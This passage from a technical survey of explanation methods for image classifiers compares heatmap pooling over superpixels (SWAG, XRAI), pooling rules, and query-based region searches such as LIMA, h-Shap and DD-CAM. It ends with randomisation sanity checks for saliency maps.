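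A jump like the one in the six-cell strip seems to happen in these X-rays too. When Qiu raised the threshold from 50% to 55%, 58% of the PACE boxes whose size could be calculated became larger, by a median factor of 1.85. A higher threshold can only remove pixels, so a box can grow only if a different component has become the largest. Someone who tested only CAM would have concluded that the rule hardly matters.

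### Averaging over superpixels

Superpixels avoid the threshold by fixing the candidate regions before anyone looks at the scores. A common algorithm, SLIC, clusters pixels that are similar in colour and close together. It starts with $K$ cluster centres spread over an image of $N$ pixels, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, recomputes the centres and repeats. The distance between a pixel and a centre combines the colour distance $d_c$ with the distance in the image $d_s$:

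$$D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2}, \qquad w_s = \sqrt{N/K}$$

A large $w_c$ makes colour count for less and gives compact, almost square superpixels, while a small one lets them follow colour boundaries more closely. The formula does not involve the classifier.

SWAG, short for "superpixels weighted by average gradients", is the simplest method of this kind. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, take the absolute scores $M_p$ from Guided Backpropagation and average them over each superpixel $R_i$:

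$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{p \in R_i} M_p$$

The method uses about 300 superpixels by default, so each average replaces roughly 170 pixel scores. It takes 0.12 seconds per image for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 seconds for LIME.

Hartley and colleagues also tested how pooling affects the ranking of pixels. They blacked out pixels in order of score, highest first, and averaged the classifier's confidence as they did so, so a lower number means that the confidence fell sooner. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation's pixel scores gave 0.074 before pooling and 0.119 after it. Pooling therefore moved some less important pixels ahead of more important ones. SWAG still did better than Grad-CAM, which got 0.142. But when Hartley and colleagues retrained a classifier of bird species after removing the pixels, the pooled scores gave the better result, 0.173 against 0.231 for the unpooled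 scores. Whether pooling loses information or filters out noise seems to depend on the test.

Averaging can't fix a weak map, however. In the same deletion test, pooling the plain gradient over superpixels gave 0.190. Pooling an edge map, which doesn't use the classifier, gave 0.188, and deleting pixels from the centre of the image outwards gave 0.177. SWAG also inherits any fault of Guided Backpropagation, including the nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" that Selvaraju and colleagues found.

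Superpixel boundaries follow colours in the image, so they may not match the boundaries of the evidence. A black-and-white pattern that the classifier treats as one feature could end up in many superpixels, each with a modest average. Hartley and colleagues replaced the colour term in SLIC with a term for the gradient, so that boundaries separate high scores from low ones. This improved the deletion result from 0.119 to 0.095. But the segments then depend on the map, so a noisy map would also produce noisy segments.

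There is also no obviously right number of superpixels. Hartley and colleagues found that the deletion result kept improving as they used more, but the overlap with annotated objects got worse beyond 200 to 300. At the extreme, every pixel is its own segment and nothing has been pooled.

More recent methods vary both the segments and the rule. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) averages the scores over a grid, superpixels or the regions of an anatomical atlas, and keeps only the ranks of those averages. Its superpixels come from an edge map averaged over the test images, so each region covers the same place in every image. This makes the images comparable if they are aligned, as medical scans often are. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) keeps every superpixel in which a set share of the pixels passes a threshold,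 and it uses the highest threshold at which those superpixels alone still give the original prediction. Finding that threshold requires querying the model. Other methods skip the heatmap and use such queries to search for a region.

### How XRAI builds a region

XRAI (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), a widely cited method for pooling Integrated Gradients, is designed to depend less on any single segmentation. It starts with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which treats the image as a graph of neighbouring pixels and joins similar ones into segments. A scale parameter mainly controls the size of the segments. XRAI runs the algorithm six times, with scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, and ignores segments of fewer than 20 pixels. Each run covers the whole image, so the segments overlap heavily, and their total area is about six times that of the image.

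XRAI then expands every segment outwards by 5 pixels. Segment boundaries usually lie along edges in the image, and the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Without the expansion, a boundary could split those scores between two segments.

The pixel scores come from Integrated Gradients with two baselines, one black and one white. Each score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the pixel's value minus the baseline's, so black pixels always score zero against a black baseline. The white baseline is included to correct this. In one of the paper's images, a black baseline alone gives a black beetle almost none of the attribution and the bright background most of it. With both baselines, the sizes of the two factors always add up to 1. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1 has a factor of size 0.1 against black and 0.9 against white.

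Finally, the program builds a mask $M$, which is empty at first. For each candidate segment $s$, it calculates the score per area of the pixels that the segment would add:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

It adds the segment with the highest value to the mask, recalculates the others and repeats until the mask covers the image or no segments are left. The order of addition is the ranking. In a photograph of a leopard, XRAI added the face first and the rest of the body later. (Kapishnikov and colleagues obtained their published results with a variant that averages over the whole enlarged mask, $s \cup M$. The two versions choose the same first segment, because the mask is empty at that point.)

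This rule favours small segments, because a segment made up of smaller candidates can never have a higher average than the best of them. If the two equal halves of a segment average 0.6 and 0.2, the whole averages 0.4, so the first half always comes before it. Felzenszwalb segments from different scales don't fit together so neatly, but the first region will still tend to come from the finer scales. Someone who reports only this region may be showing a fragment of what XRAI would highlight a few steps later. In a picture of two goldfinches, XRAI highlighted one bird at 3% of the image area and both at 10%.

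#### The two-pixel example

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify pooling with an artificial image of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A function of the two pixels outputs 1 when both have the value 127 and random values between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a 20 × 20 grid, with smooth interpolation in between. Changing either pixel's value from 127 makes the output drop sharply, so both matter equally at that point. Yet for some of these random functions, Integrated Gradients gives one of the pixels a score of zero.

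This happens because the scores depend on the network's behavior along the whole path from the baseline. Suppose that raising $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.4 early on the path and raises it by 0.4 near the end. The two effects cancel, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero and $x_2$ gets the entire change. Two networks that behave identically around the image could therefore produce different scores only because they differ on darker versions of it. The sum of the two scores doesn't have this problem, because completeness fixes it at the total change in output, which the paper gives as 1.0.

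The example is a good argument against reading single pixels, but it supports reading regions less than it may appear to. Its two pixels make up the whole image, and completeness guarantees only the sum over the whole image. In an image of a thousand pixels, the same cancellation could shift credit from one segment to another, making both segments' sums wrong. Kapishnikov and colleagues observed that larger regions covering the objects were more reliable in practice. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the scores for "cat" summed to a positive number over the cat and a negative one over the dog, even though positive and negative pixels appeared throughout.

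A correct sum may also differ from the effect of adding the region. In the bird picture with four patches, revealing only the head raises the output from 0 to 1, but Integrated Gradients gives the head 2/3.

#### How well XRAI performs

XRAI beat Grad-CAM in the localisation test, which used ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate object pixels from background pixels, was 0.836 for XRAI and 0.742 for Grad-CAM. Part of this advantage probably comes from the segmentation, because segments follow the outlines of objects, while Grad-CAM's blobs come from a coarse grid. Pooling Grad-CAM over the same segments would show how much of the difference is due to the scores.

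A second test uses the classifier itself. Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred the whole image, then sharpened it again in order of the scores and recorded the classifier's output as they went. They plotted the results as performance information curves, with the compressed file size of the partly sharpened image on the horizontal axis as a proxy for the information in it. The softmax information curve shows the classifier's confidence in the original label relative to its confidence on the original image, and the accuracy information curve shows the share of correct predictions. A larger area under either curve is better.

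| | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Edge map | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM are nearly level here, and Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on the softmax curve for ResNet-50. XRAI is clearly better at outlining objects, but it has no similar lead in finding the parts of the image needed for classification. Hartley and colleagues later found a similar result in their deletion test, where both methods scored 0.105 for VGG-16.

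For ResNet-50, pooling improved on the pixel scores that XRAI starts from, raising the result from 0.575 to 0.749. But the horizontal axis measures file size, which favours pooled maps. Isolated sharp pixels in a blurred image compress badly, so a scattered map increases the file size quickly. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size over area partly because area penalises connected regions. In Hartley and colleagues' deletion test, which counts pixels, the unpooled scores did better.

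The XRAI paper also reports that in pictures with two objects, such as two snails or two birds, Grad-CAM often highlighted the space between them. One possible reason is that a late-layer cell lying between the objects receives input from both. Someone who reports only the brightest spot would then name a piece of background. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this in a few example images and don't say how often it happens. They also found that Grad-CAM tends to start from one spot and grow outwards, for instance from one eye of a spaniel, whereas XRAI picked out both eyes and the snout separately.

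### Named parts across many images

Superpixels have no names, so "superpixel 31" in one photograph is unrelated to "superpixel 31" in the next. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) pools the scores over named parts instead. A segmentation model called DINO-X searches each image for a list of parts, and the program records the average score of each part it finds. The resulting Segment Attribution Table has one row per part, and tables from many images can be combined.

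To explain what VGG-16 uses to recognise Chihuahuas, Hinns and Martens had ChatGPT suggest twelve characteristic parts and then edited the list. They ran the method on 100 photographs. The eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face, with no statistically significant difference between the ears and the head. This ranking is better evidence of what the classifier generally relies on than a single heatmap could be, but it doesn't show that the eyes were decisive in any particular photograph.

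Because not every photograph contains every part, the tables can be combined in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a part's score over the images in which it was found. Absolute aggregation averages over all the images and counts a missing part as zero. Suppose a watermark scores 0.9 in 10 of 100 images and the mane scores 0.2 in all of them. The watermark's average is 0.9 under relative aggregation but only 0.09 under absolute aggregation, which puts it below the mane's 0.2. Hinns and Martens warn that the absolute version favours parts that the segmentation model detects often and can hide rare cases, so they report both.

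To test the method on a shortcut they had planted, they placed a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures and trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras. The tables showed a strong influence of the watermark once 15% of the zebra pictures carried it, but the gap in accuracy between test images with and without the watermark stayed small until the share passed 25%.

This is good evidence that averages over parts can reveal a shortcut that a small accuracy gap would hide. However, Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of parts, in place of "neck", and a shortcut that nobody lists would not appear in the table. The rank is also a poor measure of how strongly the classifier relies on a part. As the share of marked pictures rose above 25%, the watermark's average rank only moved from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points,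 by which time the classifier was using only the watermark.

### The pooling rule can choose the winner

Even with fixed attribution scores and segments, the choice of the top region can depend entirely on how the scores are combined. For example, suppose segment 1 has 100 pixels with a score of 0.5 each, segment 2 has 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.1 each, and segment 3 has 100 pixels with a score of +0.9 each and another 100 with −0.9 each.

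| | Signed mean | Sum | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Segment 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Segment 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Segment 1 has the highest signed mean, segment 2 the highest sum and segment 3 the highest absolute mean. XRAI first picks the segment with the highest signed mean, while SWAG averages absolute scores. If the scores satisfy completeness, the sum is a segment's share of the output, which is arguably the closest match to "the region that contributed most". Segment Attribution Tables take the signed mean and then drop the sign, which would also put segment 1 first. Hinns and Martens chose this order so that opposite signs cancel and segments with consistent scores rank higher.

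The sum measures a segment's total contribution, so it favours large segments, while the signed mean measures how concentrated that contribution is. The absolute mean measures how strongly the pixels affect the output in either direction. This may be more useful for segment 3, whose positive and negative scores cancel in the sum even though the classifier responds strongly to its 200 pixels.

Even under a fixed pooling rule, the same heatmap can produce different rankings depending on how the software segments the image. If the software had divided segment 2 into ten equal pieces, each would have a sum of 10, and segment 1 would come first under the sum as well. If it had separated the positive half of segment 3 from the negative half, the positive half would have the highest signed mean, at 0.9.

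The effect also appears in real images. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise whether a lung scan had been taken with a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out. They pooled the maps from several attribution methods with the XRAI procedure and compared the top regions with areas an expert had marked as relevant, using the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. With signed scores, SmoothGrad reached 0.58 and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline only 0.36. With absolute scores, Integrated Gradients did better, at 0.63 against 0.55 for SmoothGrad.

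Brocki and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with an expert doesn't prove that the classifier used the marked areas. They also tested the classifier itself by masking pixels in order from the lowest signed score upwards. Accuracy fell quickly for most methods, so many pixels with negative scores must have supported the correct prediction. This contradicts the assumption behind XRAI that negative regions contain evidence for competing classes.

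The sign is particularly hard to interpret with both a black and a white baseline. The dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1 has a factor of +0.1 relative to black and −0.9 relative to white, so the same gradient can count for the class in one map and against it in the other. Brocki and colleagues recommend checking for each model whether absolute scores work better. They also point out that averaging inside a segment cancels some scores, and suggest using a different statistic or drawing the segments on the heatmap.

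### Some segment always comes first

Some segment always ranks highest, even when the heatmap contains no information. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 SLIC segments in the region map it selected for a detector of forged review photographs. If the scores of 48 segments were independent random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

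The probability that at least one segment lies more than two standard deviations above the mean is

$$1 - 0.977^{48} \approx 0.67$$

In about two out of three maps of pure noise, the top segment would look exceptional by a common rule of thumb. With SWAG's 300 segments, the highest score in such a map would average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing an image into more segments makes the top one stand out more, even when the map is pure noise.

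Differences in segment size add a further bias. If the pixel scores are independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean over $n$ pixels has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The mean of a 20-pixel segment then varies ten times as much as that of a 2,000-pixel segment, so a small segment tends to rank first by mean. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so a large segment tends to rank first by sum. Neighbouring scores in real heatmaps are usually correlated, which weakens both effects but doesn't remove them.

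A statistical test that ignores how the region was chosen will be misleading for the same reason. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, demonstrate this with brain scans. They thresholded a CAM map to get a region, and compared the average brightness of that region with the same area in a scan of a healthy person. Their corrected p-value asks how often noise would produce a difference $T$ at least as large as the observed one, counting only the cases in which the same region $\mathcal{M}$ would have been selected:

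$$p = \mathbb{P}\big(|T| \ge |T_{\mathrm{obs}}| \;\big|\; \mathcal{M} = \mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{obs}}\big)$$

The full version of the test adds a technical condition that makes the calculation possible. For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00, which would suggest a real finding, and the corrected p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. The test assumes that the noise is normal with a known variance. It also concerns the brightness of the scan, so a low p-value means the region looks different from healthy tissue. The classifier might still have relied on something else.

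A region's rank is much more informative when reported with its lead over the next region and a control. In the noise example with 48 segments, the top segment leads the second by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, so a lead of that size should carry no weight. As a control, an analyst can run a random map through the same segments and pooling rule, as Hartley and colleagues did, and check how often its top segment does as well. When the output is a box, Qiu's control keeps the box's size and changes only its position. For enlarged hearts, which always lie in roughly the same part of a chest X-ray, a box at a fixed position met a loose overlap criterion every time, so a heatmap's perfect score on that finding would be no evidence that it had located anything.

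## Searching the model for a region instead of pooling a heatmap

Pooling ranks the segments of a heatmap without checking whether the top one would produce the prediction. A search checks this by replacing parts of the image, running the classifier on the result (each run is called a query), and using the output to choose which parts to try next. It stops when it finds a small region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the image is replaced, or one whose replacement changes the prediction. An image divided into 49 parts has about 563 trillion combinations of kept and replaced parts, so every method tests only some of them, and how it chooses them determines what it can guarantee about its region.

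### Optimising a mask

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed one of the first searches of this kind in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). They argued that most heatmaps were heuristic pictures with no clear meaning, and that an explanation should describe how the output depends on the input. Their method learns a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a value from 0 (fully replaced) to 1 (fully kept). To find a sufficient region, a program can adjust the mask step by step to maximise

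$$\Phi(m \otimes x) - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the class score, $m \otimes x$ is the image after the replacement, and the second term penalises masks that keep a lot of the image. A further term keeps the mask smooth.

The weight $\lambda$ has no natural value, and its value can determine which region the search selects. Suppose one mask keeps 5% of the image and scores 0.6, while another keeps 20% and scores 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 1, subtracting $\lambda$ times the fraction kept leaves 0.55 and 0.70, so the search selects the larger region. If $\lambda$ is 3, the results are 0.45 and 0.30, so it selects the smaller one.

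*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces the penalty with an area budget. The user fixes the share $a$ of the image to keep, and the program looks for the best mask of that size within a set $\mathcal{M}$ of smooth masks ($|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels):

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\ \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

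The program repeats this for several areas and reports the smallest one whose mask raises the score to a chosen level $\Phi_0$. This mask is "extremal" because no smaller area reaches that level. It therefore provides information about a family of altered images, whereas a gradient or a LIME model only approximates the classifier near the original image.

The mask is extremal only if the program has found the best mask for each area size, and step-by-step optimisation can get stuck at a mask that is better only than similar masks. A user can confirm that the reported region is sufficient under the replacement used, but can't rule out that a smaller one would also be sufficient. The smoothness rule also excludes scattered pixels, even if the classifier relies on them.

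### Adding parts greedily

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LESS IS MORE*, divide the image into parts and add them one at a time. At each step the program tries every remaining part and keeps the one that gives the set $S$ of chosen parts the highest score:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \lambda_1 s_{\text{cons}} + \lambda_2 s_{\text{colla}} + \lambda_3 s_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_4 s_{\text{eff}}$$

The consistency score $s_{\text{cons}}$ measures how closely the network's features for the chosen parts match a target, such as its features for the whole image. The collaboration score $s_{\text{colla}}$ is 1 minus the same similarity for the rest of the image, so it is higher when less evidence remains outside the region. These two scores roughly correspond to sufficiency and necessity. The confidence score rewards certainty about any class, and the effectiveness score rewards parts that differ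 from one another.

The 2024 method needs a heatmap because it forms its parts by grouping patches that rank similarly in an existing one. On bird photographs, its deletion result was 0.061 with these parts and 0.106 with a plain 7 × 7 grid (lower is better). The method is better described as refining a heatmap than as replacing one. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, LIMA, which uses superpixels and needs no heatmap. LIMA also changes the formula's four weights, in order, from 1 each to 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01.

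#### Submodularity and its failure

A score is submodular if a part adds less when more parts are already present. For any set $A$ inside a larger set $B$, and any part $\alpha$ outside both,

$$\mathcal{F}(A \cup \{\alpha\}) - \mathcal{F}(A) \ \ge\ \mathcal{F}(B \cup \{\alpha\}) - \mathcal{F}(B)$$

If the score also never falls when a part is added, a theorem from 1978 guarantees that greedy selection of $k$ parts reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score possible with $k$ parts. The guarantee covers only the score, so the greedy region and the best region might have no part in common.

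Networks can easily violate the condition, because some evidence only counts in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a bird's wing and tail are both visible, and otherwise outputs 0.1 for each visible background patch, of which there are two. Adding the wing to an empty image leaves the output at 0, but adding it when the tail is already visible raises the output to 1. If the score is the output, a greedy search for two parts picks both background patches and reaches 0.2, although the wing and tail would reach 1.

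The collaboration score helps in this case because hiding the wing in the full picture lowers the output from 1 to 0.2. If outputs replace feature similarities and LIMA's weights of 20 and 5 are kept, the wing scores 5 × 0.8 = 4 and a background patch scores 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the search starts with the wing and then adds the tail. But if the picture contains a second bird, hiding one wing doesn't change the output, and the search picks the background patches again.

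The 2024 paper's proof of submodularity assumes that each part is small enough for its effect to be almost linear, and that each part contributes to the explanation. The paper divides bird photographs into 25 parts, each covering 4% of the image. Chen and colleagues later counted steps at which adding one part changed the output by more than 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with small, linear effects. These jumps were more common in larger models and in misclassified images.

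The LIMA paper includes a similar theorem for its own search, but its revised text discusses the search "without asserting a submodular approximation bound". *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses LIMA to retrain classifiers, doesn't rely on a formal guarantee either. The remaining evidence for the region is the model's measured output for the chosen parts on a black background. The search doesn't remove parts that later additions have made unnecessary, so the region may not be minimal.

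#### How well LIMA performs

At each step, LIMA adds the most useful part to the top of the ranking and moves one of the least useful to the bottom. For 49 parts, this cuts the number of queries from 2,500 to at most 1,660. On ImageBind, a large model for images and other kinds of data, the time per image fell from 32 to 20 seconds, but the insertion score also fell, from 0.810 to 0.746. This score is the model's average output as parts are restored in order of rank, so higher is better.

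Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network:

| | ResNet-101, deletion | ResNet-101, insertion | ViT-L, deletion | ViT-L, insertion | Forward queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.240 | 80 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.195 | 0.618 | 500 |
| 2024 method | 0.064 | 0.506 | 0.127 | 0.672 | not given |
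| LIMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 0.099 | 0.741 | 1,660 |

LIMA clearly leads on insertion. It also did better than iGOS++, a more recent mask optimiser, which reached 0.378 on ResNet-101 and took 20 seconds per image, while LIMA took 5.

But LIMA's two main terms reward nearly the same things as the insertion and deletion tests, so a good result on those tests partly follows from its design. A third measure, μFidelity, is further from what LIMA optimises. It is the correlation between the importance of the replaced parts and the resulting drop in output. On ResNet-101, LIMA scored 0.42, behind the plain gradient at 0.46 and HSIC-Attribution, a method based on random masks, at 0.58. Chen and colleagues argue that this measure may be incomplete because a network's output isn't necessarily a sum of separate contributions. LIMA seems better at finding parts that work together than at scoring each part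 individually.

LIMA's regions aren't always small. Jiao and colleagues stop the search when the chosen parts alone give the predicted class a confidence of 0.7. On an ordinary ViT-B/16, the regions covered 55% of the image on average. Retraining the classifier to use matching evidence in an image and its mirror image reduced this to 31%. ReX's sufficient regions, which only have to keep the top label, covered about 4%, although the two methods were tested on different models and divide the image differently.

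### Splitting the image into quarters

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduces h-Shap, which saves queries by discarding large areas early. It divides the image into quarters and computes their four Shapley values exactly, which takes $2^4 = 16$ queries. It then drops every quarter whose value is below a threshold, divides the others again and continues down to a minimum size. In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, reaching one relevant 32 × 32 pixel part takes five rounds, or at most 80 queries.

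The Shapley values h-Shap computes are exact if the classifier responds whenever at least one relevant part of the image is visible. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if any cell is infected. h-Shap's result then includes every infected cell, whereas a minimal sufficient region would need only one. In three tasks of this kind, h-Shap was ten to a hundred times faster than other Shapley methods, and its maps matched the known objects better.

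The assumption fails when the parts become smaller than the object. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels isn't enough to recognise an infected cell, so the map becomes unreliable. A cell split between two quarters can cause the same problem, because neither half may be recognisable alone. The results also depend on the replacement value, which in these tests was the average training image.

### Removing units until no single one can go

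Programmers use delta debugging to reduce an input that crashes a program to the few parts needed for the crash. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker et al., 2026) uses it to reduce a network's internal units to a set that preserves the top label when all other units are set to zero. The units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer in a convolutional network, or the patch tokens that enter the last block in a vision transformer.

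The program splits the units into two groups and sets one group to zero. If the label stays the same, it discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it divides the units into smaller groups, down to single units if necessary. In Khadka and colleagues' example, only units 2 and 4 out of eight matter. The program discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3. It then stops because removing either remaining unit changes the label.

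The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one unit changes the label. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the smallest possible set, which is too hard to compute in general, and that several 1-minimal sets may exist. The order in which the program lists the patches can alone determine which of these sets the user sees. The classifier from earlier outputs "bird" for the head alone, or for the wing and tail together. If the program lists the patches as wing, tail, head, sky, it discards the first two and ends with the head. If it lists the head and sky first, it discards those and ends with the wing and tail.

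For networks such as ResNet-50, whose final layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit only once. They state that this gives the same guarantee, but it can fail when some units count against the predicted class. Suppose three units contribute +1, +3 and −3.5 to the lead of "sheep" over "cow", for a total of 0.5. Removing the first or the second unit reverses the lead, so the program keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 4. The first unit is no longer needed, but the program doesn't test it again. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would solve this.

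A larger difficulty is that the units are not regions. A feature map covers the whole image, so a minimal set of feature maps doesn't identify a place. DD-CAM weights each map in the set by how much the logit falls without it, adds the maps up and enlarges the sum into a heatmap. The guarantee applies to the feature maps, so the pixels under the bright area may not be enough to preserve the label. In a transformer, the class token always stays in place and already contains information from all the patches through earlier blocks, so the label could survive with very few patch tokens even if the original prediction drew on many patches.

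Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average drop in confidence when the classifier is given only what the heatmap highlights, so lower is better. Score-CAM and Recipro-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that don't use gradients.

| | Three CNNs with a linear final stage | Three VGG networks | Two vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.083 |
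| Grad-CAM | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.785 |
| Score-CAM | 0.165 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.151 | 0.174 | 0.138 |

DD-CAM's advantage is small for convolutional networks and larger for transformers, where Grad-CAM is a weak baseline. When the highlighted area was masked instead, its lead over the best other method was at most 0.005 in each group. On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for Recipro-CAM and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. These results suggest that discarding unneeded units gives a somewhat cleaner heatmap, but they don't test whether the highlighted area is a minimal region.

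### Fragments that mean nothing to a person

A search without a smoothness rule or large parts can return scattered pixels. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) search for "sufficient input subsets" by backward selection. The program starts from the whole image, repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least, and reports the smallest remaining set that still reaches a threshold $\tau$. Masking the next pixel would take the confidence below $\tau$, and masking any other would reduce it at least as much, so no single pixel can be removed from the set.

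*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), which applies the method to models of program code, gives the stricter condition that no smaller set inside the subset may reach $\tau$. Backward selection ensures this only if the model is monotonic.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) used such subsets to examine popular convolutional networks. It defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in regions "that contain no semantically salient features". On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, networks stayed confident with 95% of the image masked, though people could not recognise anything in the remaining pixels.

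The central objection to searching is that a region can satisfy the formal definition of sufficiency and still explain nothing to the person who asked. One reply is that the region's sufficiency is still a fact about the model. If a few pixels from a ruler are enough for a network to predict cancer, its developers need to know, and a method that returns only sensible-looking regions could hide the problem. *Overinterpretation* therefore argues against biasing the extracted pixels towards what people expect to see. Networks trained on these pixel subsets alone also reached high test accuracy, which shows that the subsets carry real information. The size of a subset often indicated whether the full image was classified correctly.

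Critics can object that the unfamiliar background may create the effect, as in the earlier "balloon" example. The retraining result doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the fragments contain information about the class. The original network may still have relied on something else when classifying the whole photograph.

*Overinterpretation* tested two remedies, and the results partly support each side. Input dropout, which masks random pixels during training, and combining several networks both led to subsets with more recognisable content. Dropout makes masked images familiar to the network, so critics would expect it to help if unfamiliar backgrounds were part of the problem. But dropout also changes what a network learns, and neither remedy removed the effect completely.

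DD-CAM avoids blank pixels by masking inside the network. Khadka and colleagues consider zero a natural sign of absence there, which is plausible for one feature map, since it is often zero at many positions anyway. But setting hundreds of maps to zero together could produce a state that no photograph would cause. In a transformer, a token of zeros still receives a share of the attention, so it isn't absent.

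More recent results also show why a region shouldn't be dismissed just because it looks wrong. In a photograph of a clownfish, HSIC-Attribution marked the fish more neatly than LIMA did, but the model, LanguageBind, did not respond when that area was revealed. LIMA's region included some of the surroundings, and with those visible the model recognised the fish.

Chen and colleagues also used LIMA to search for evidence of the correct class in photographs that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, had misclassified. By revealing at most a quarter of the image, LIMA raised CLIP's confidence in that class to 57% on average, compared with 27% for RISE. A search can therefore find strong support for a label that the model didn't choose. Chen and colleagues interpret these regions as counterfactual evidence about the model, not as "formally identified causes".

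## Whether the map depends on what the model learned

A search runs the classifier on its region before reporting it, so the result depends on the classifier. A region pooled from a heatmap may simply follow the shapes in the photograph, in which case a classifier that had learned nothing would lead to much the same region. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomisation tests for this problem. In both, researchers erase what a network has learned, compute the heatmap again and compare it with the original. If the two maps hardly differ, the attribution method is no use for finding faults in the model, because the map would look the same with or without them.

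### Random weights and random labels

In the weight test, researchers replace trained weights with random numbers. They can do this as a cascade, starting at the output layer and re-initialising one more layer at each step until the whole network is random. They can also re-initialise only one layer to see how much the map depends on it.

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design on them. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so the network could only memorise them. They trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for over 95% of its training images, although it did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't explain how the images relate to their labels. For example, if randomly reassigning the diagnoses in the training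 data didn't change the heatmap for a CT scan, the heatmap wouldn't explain anything about the diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. They trained both of these small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The label test used only the small networks.

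Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average level and local pattern of two maps in small windows. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

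### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also applied Guided Backpropagation to an Inception v4 network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were "virtually indistinguishable".

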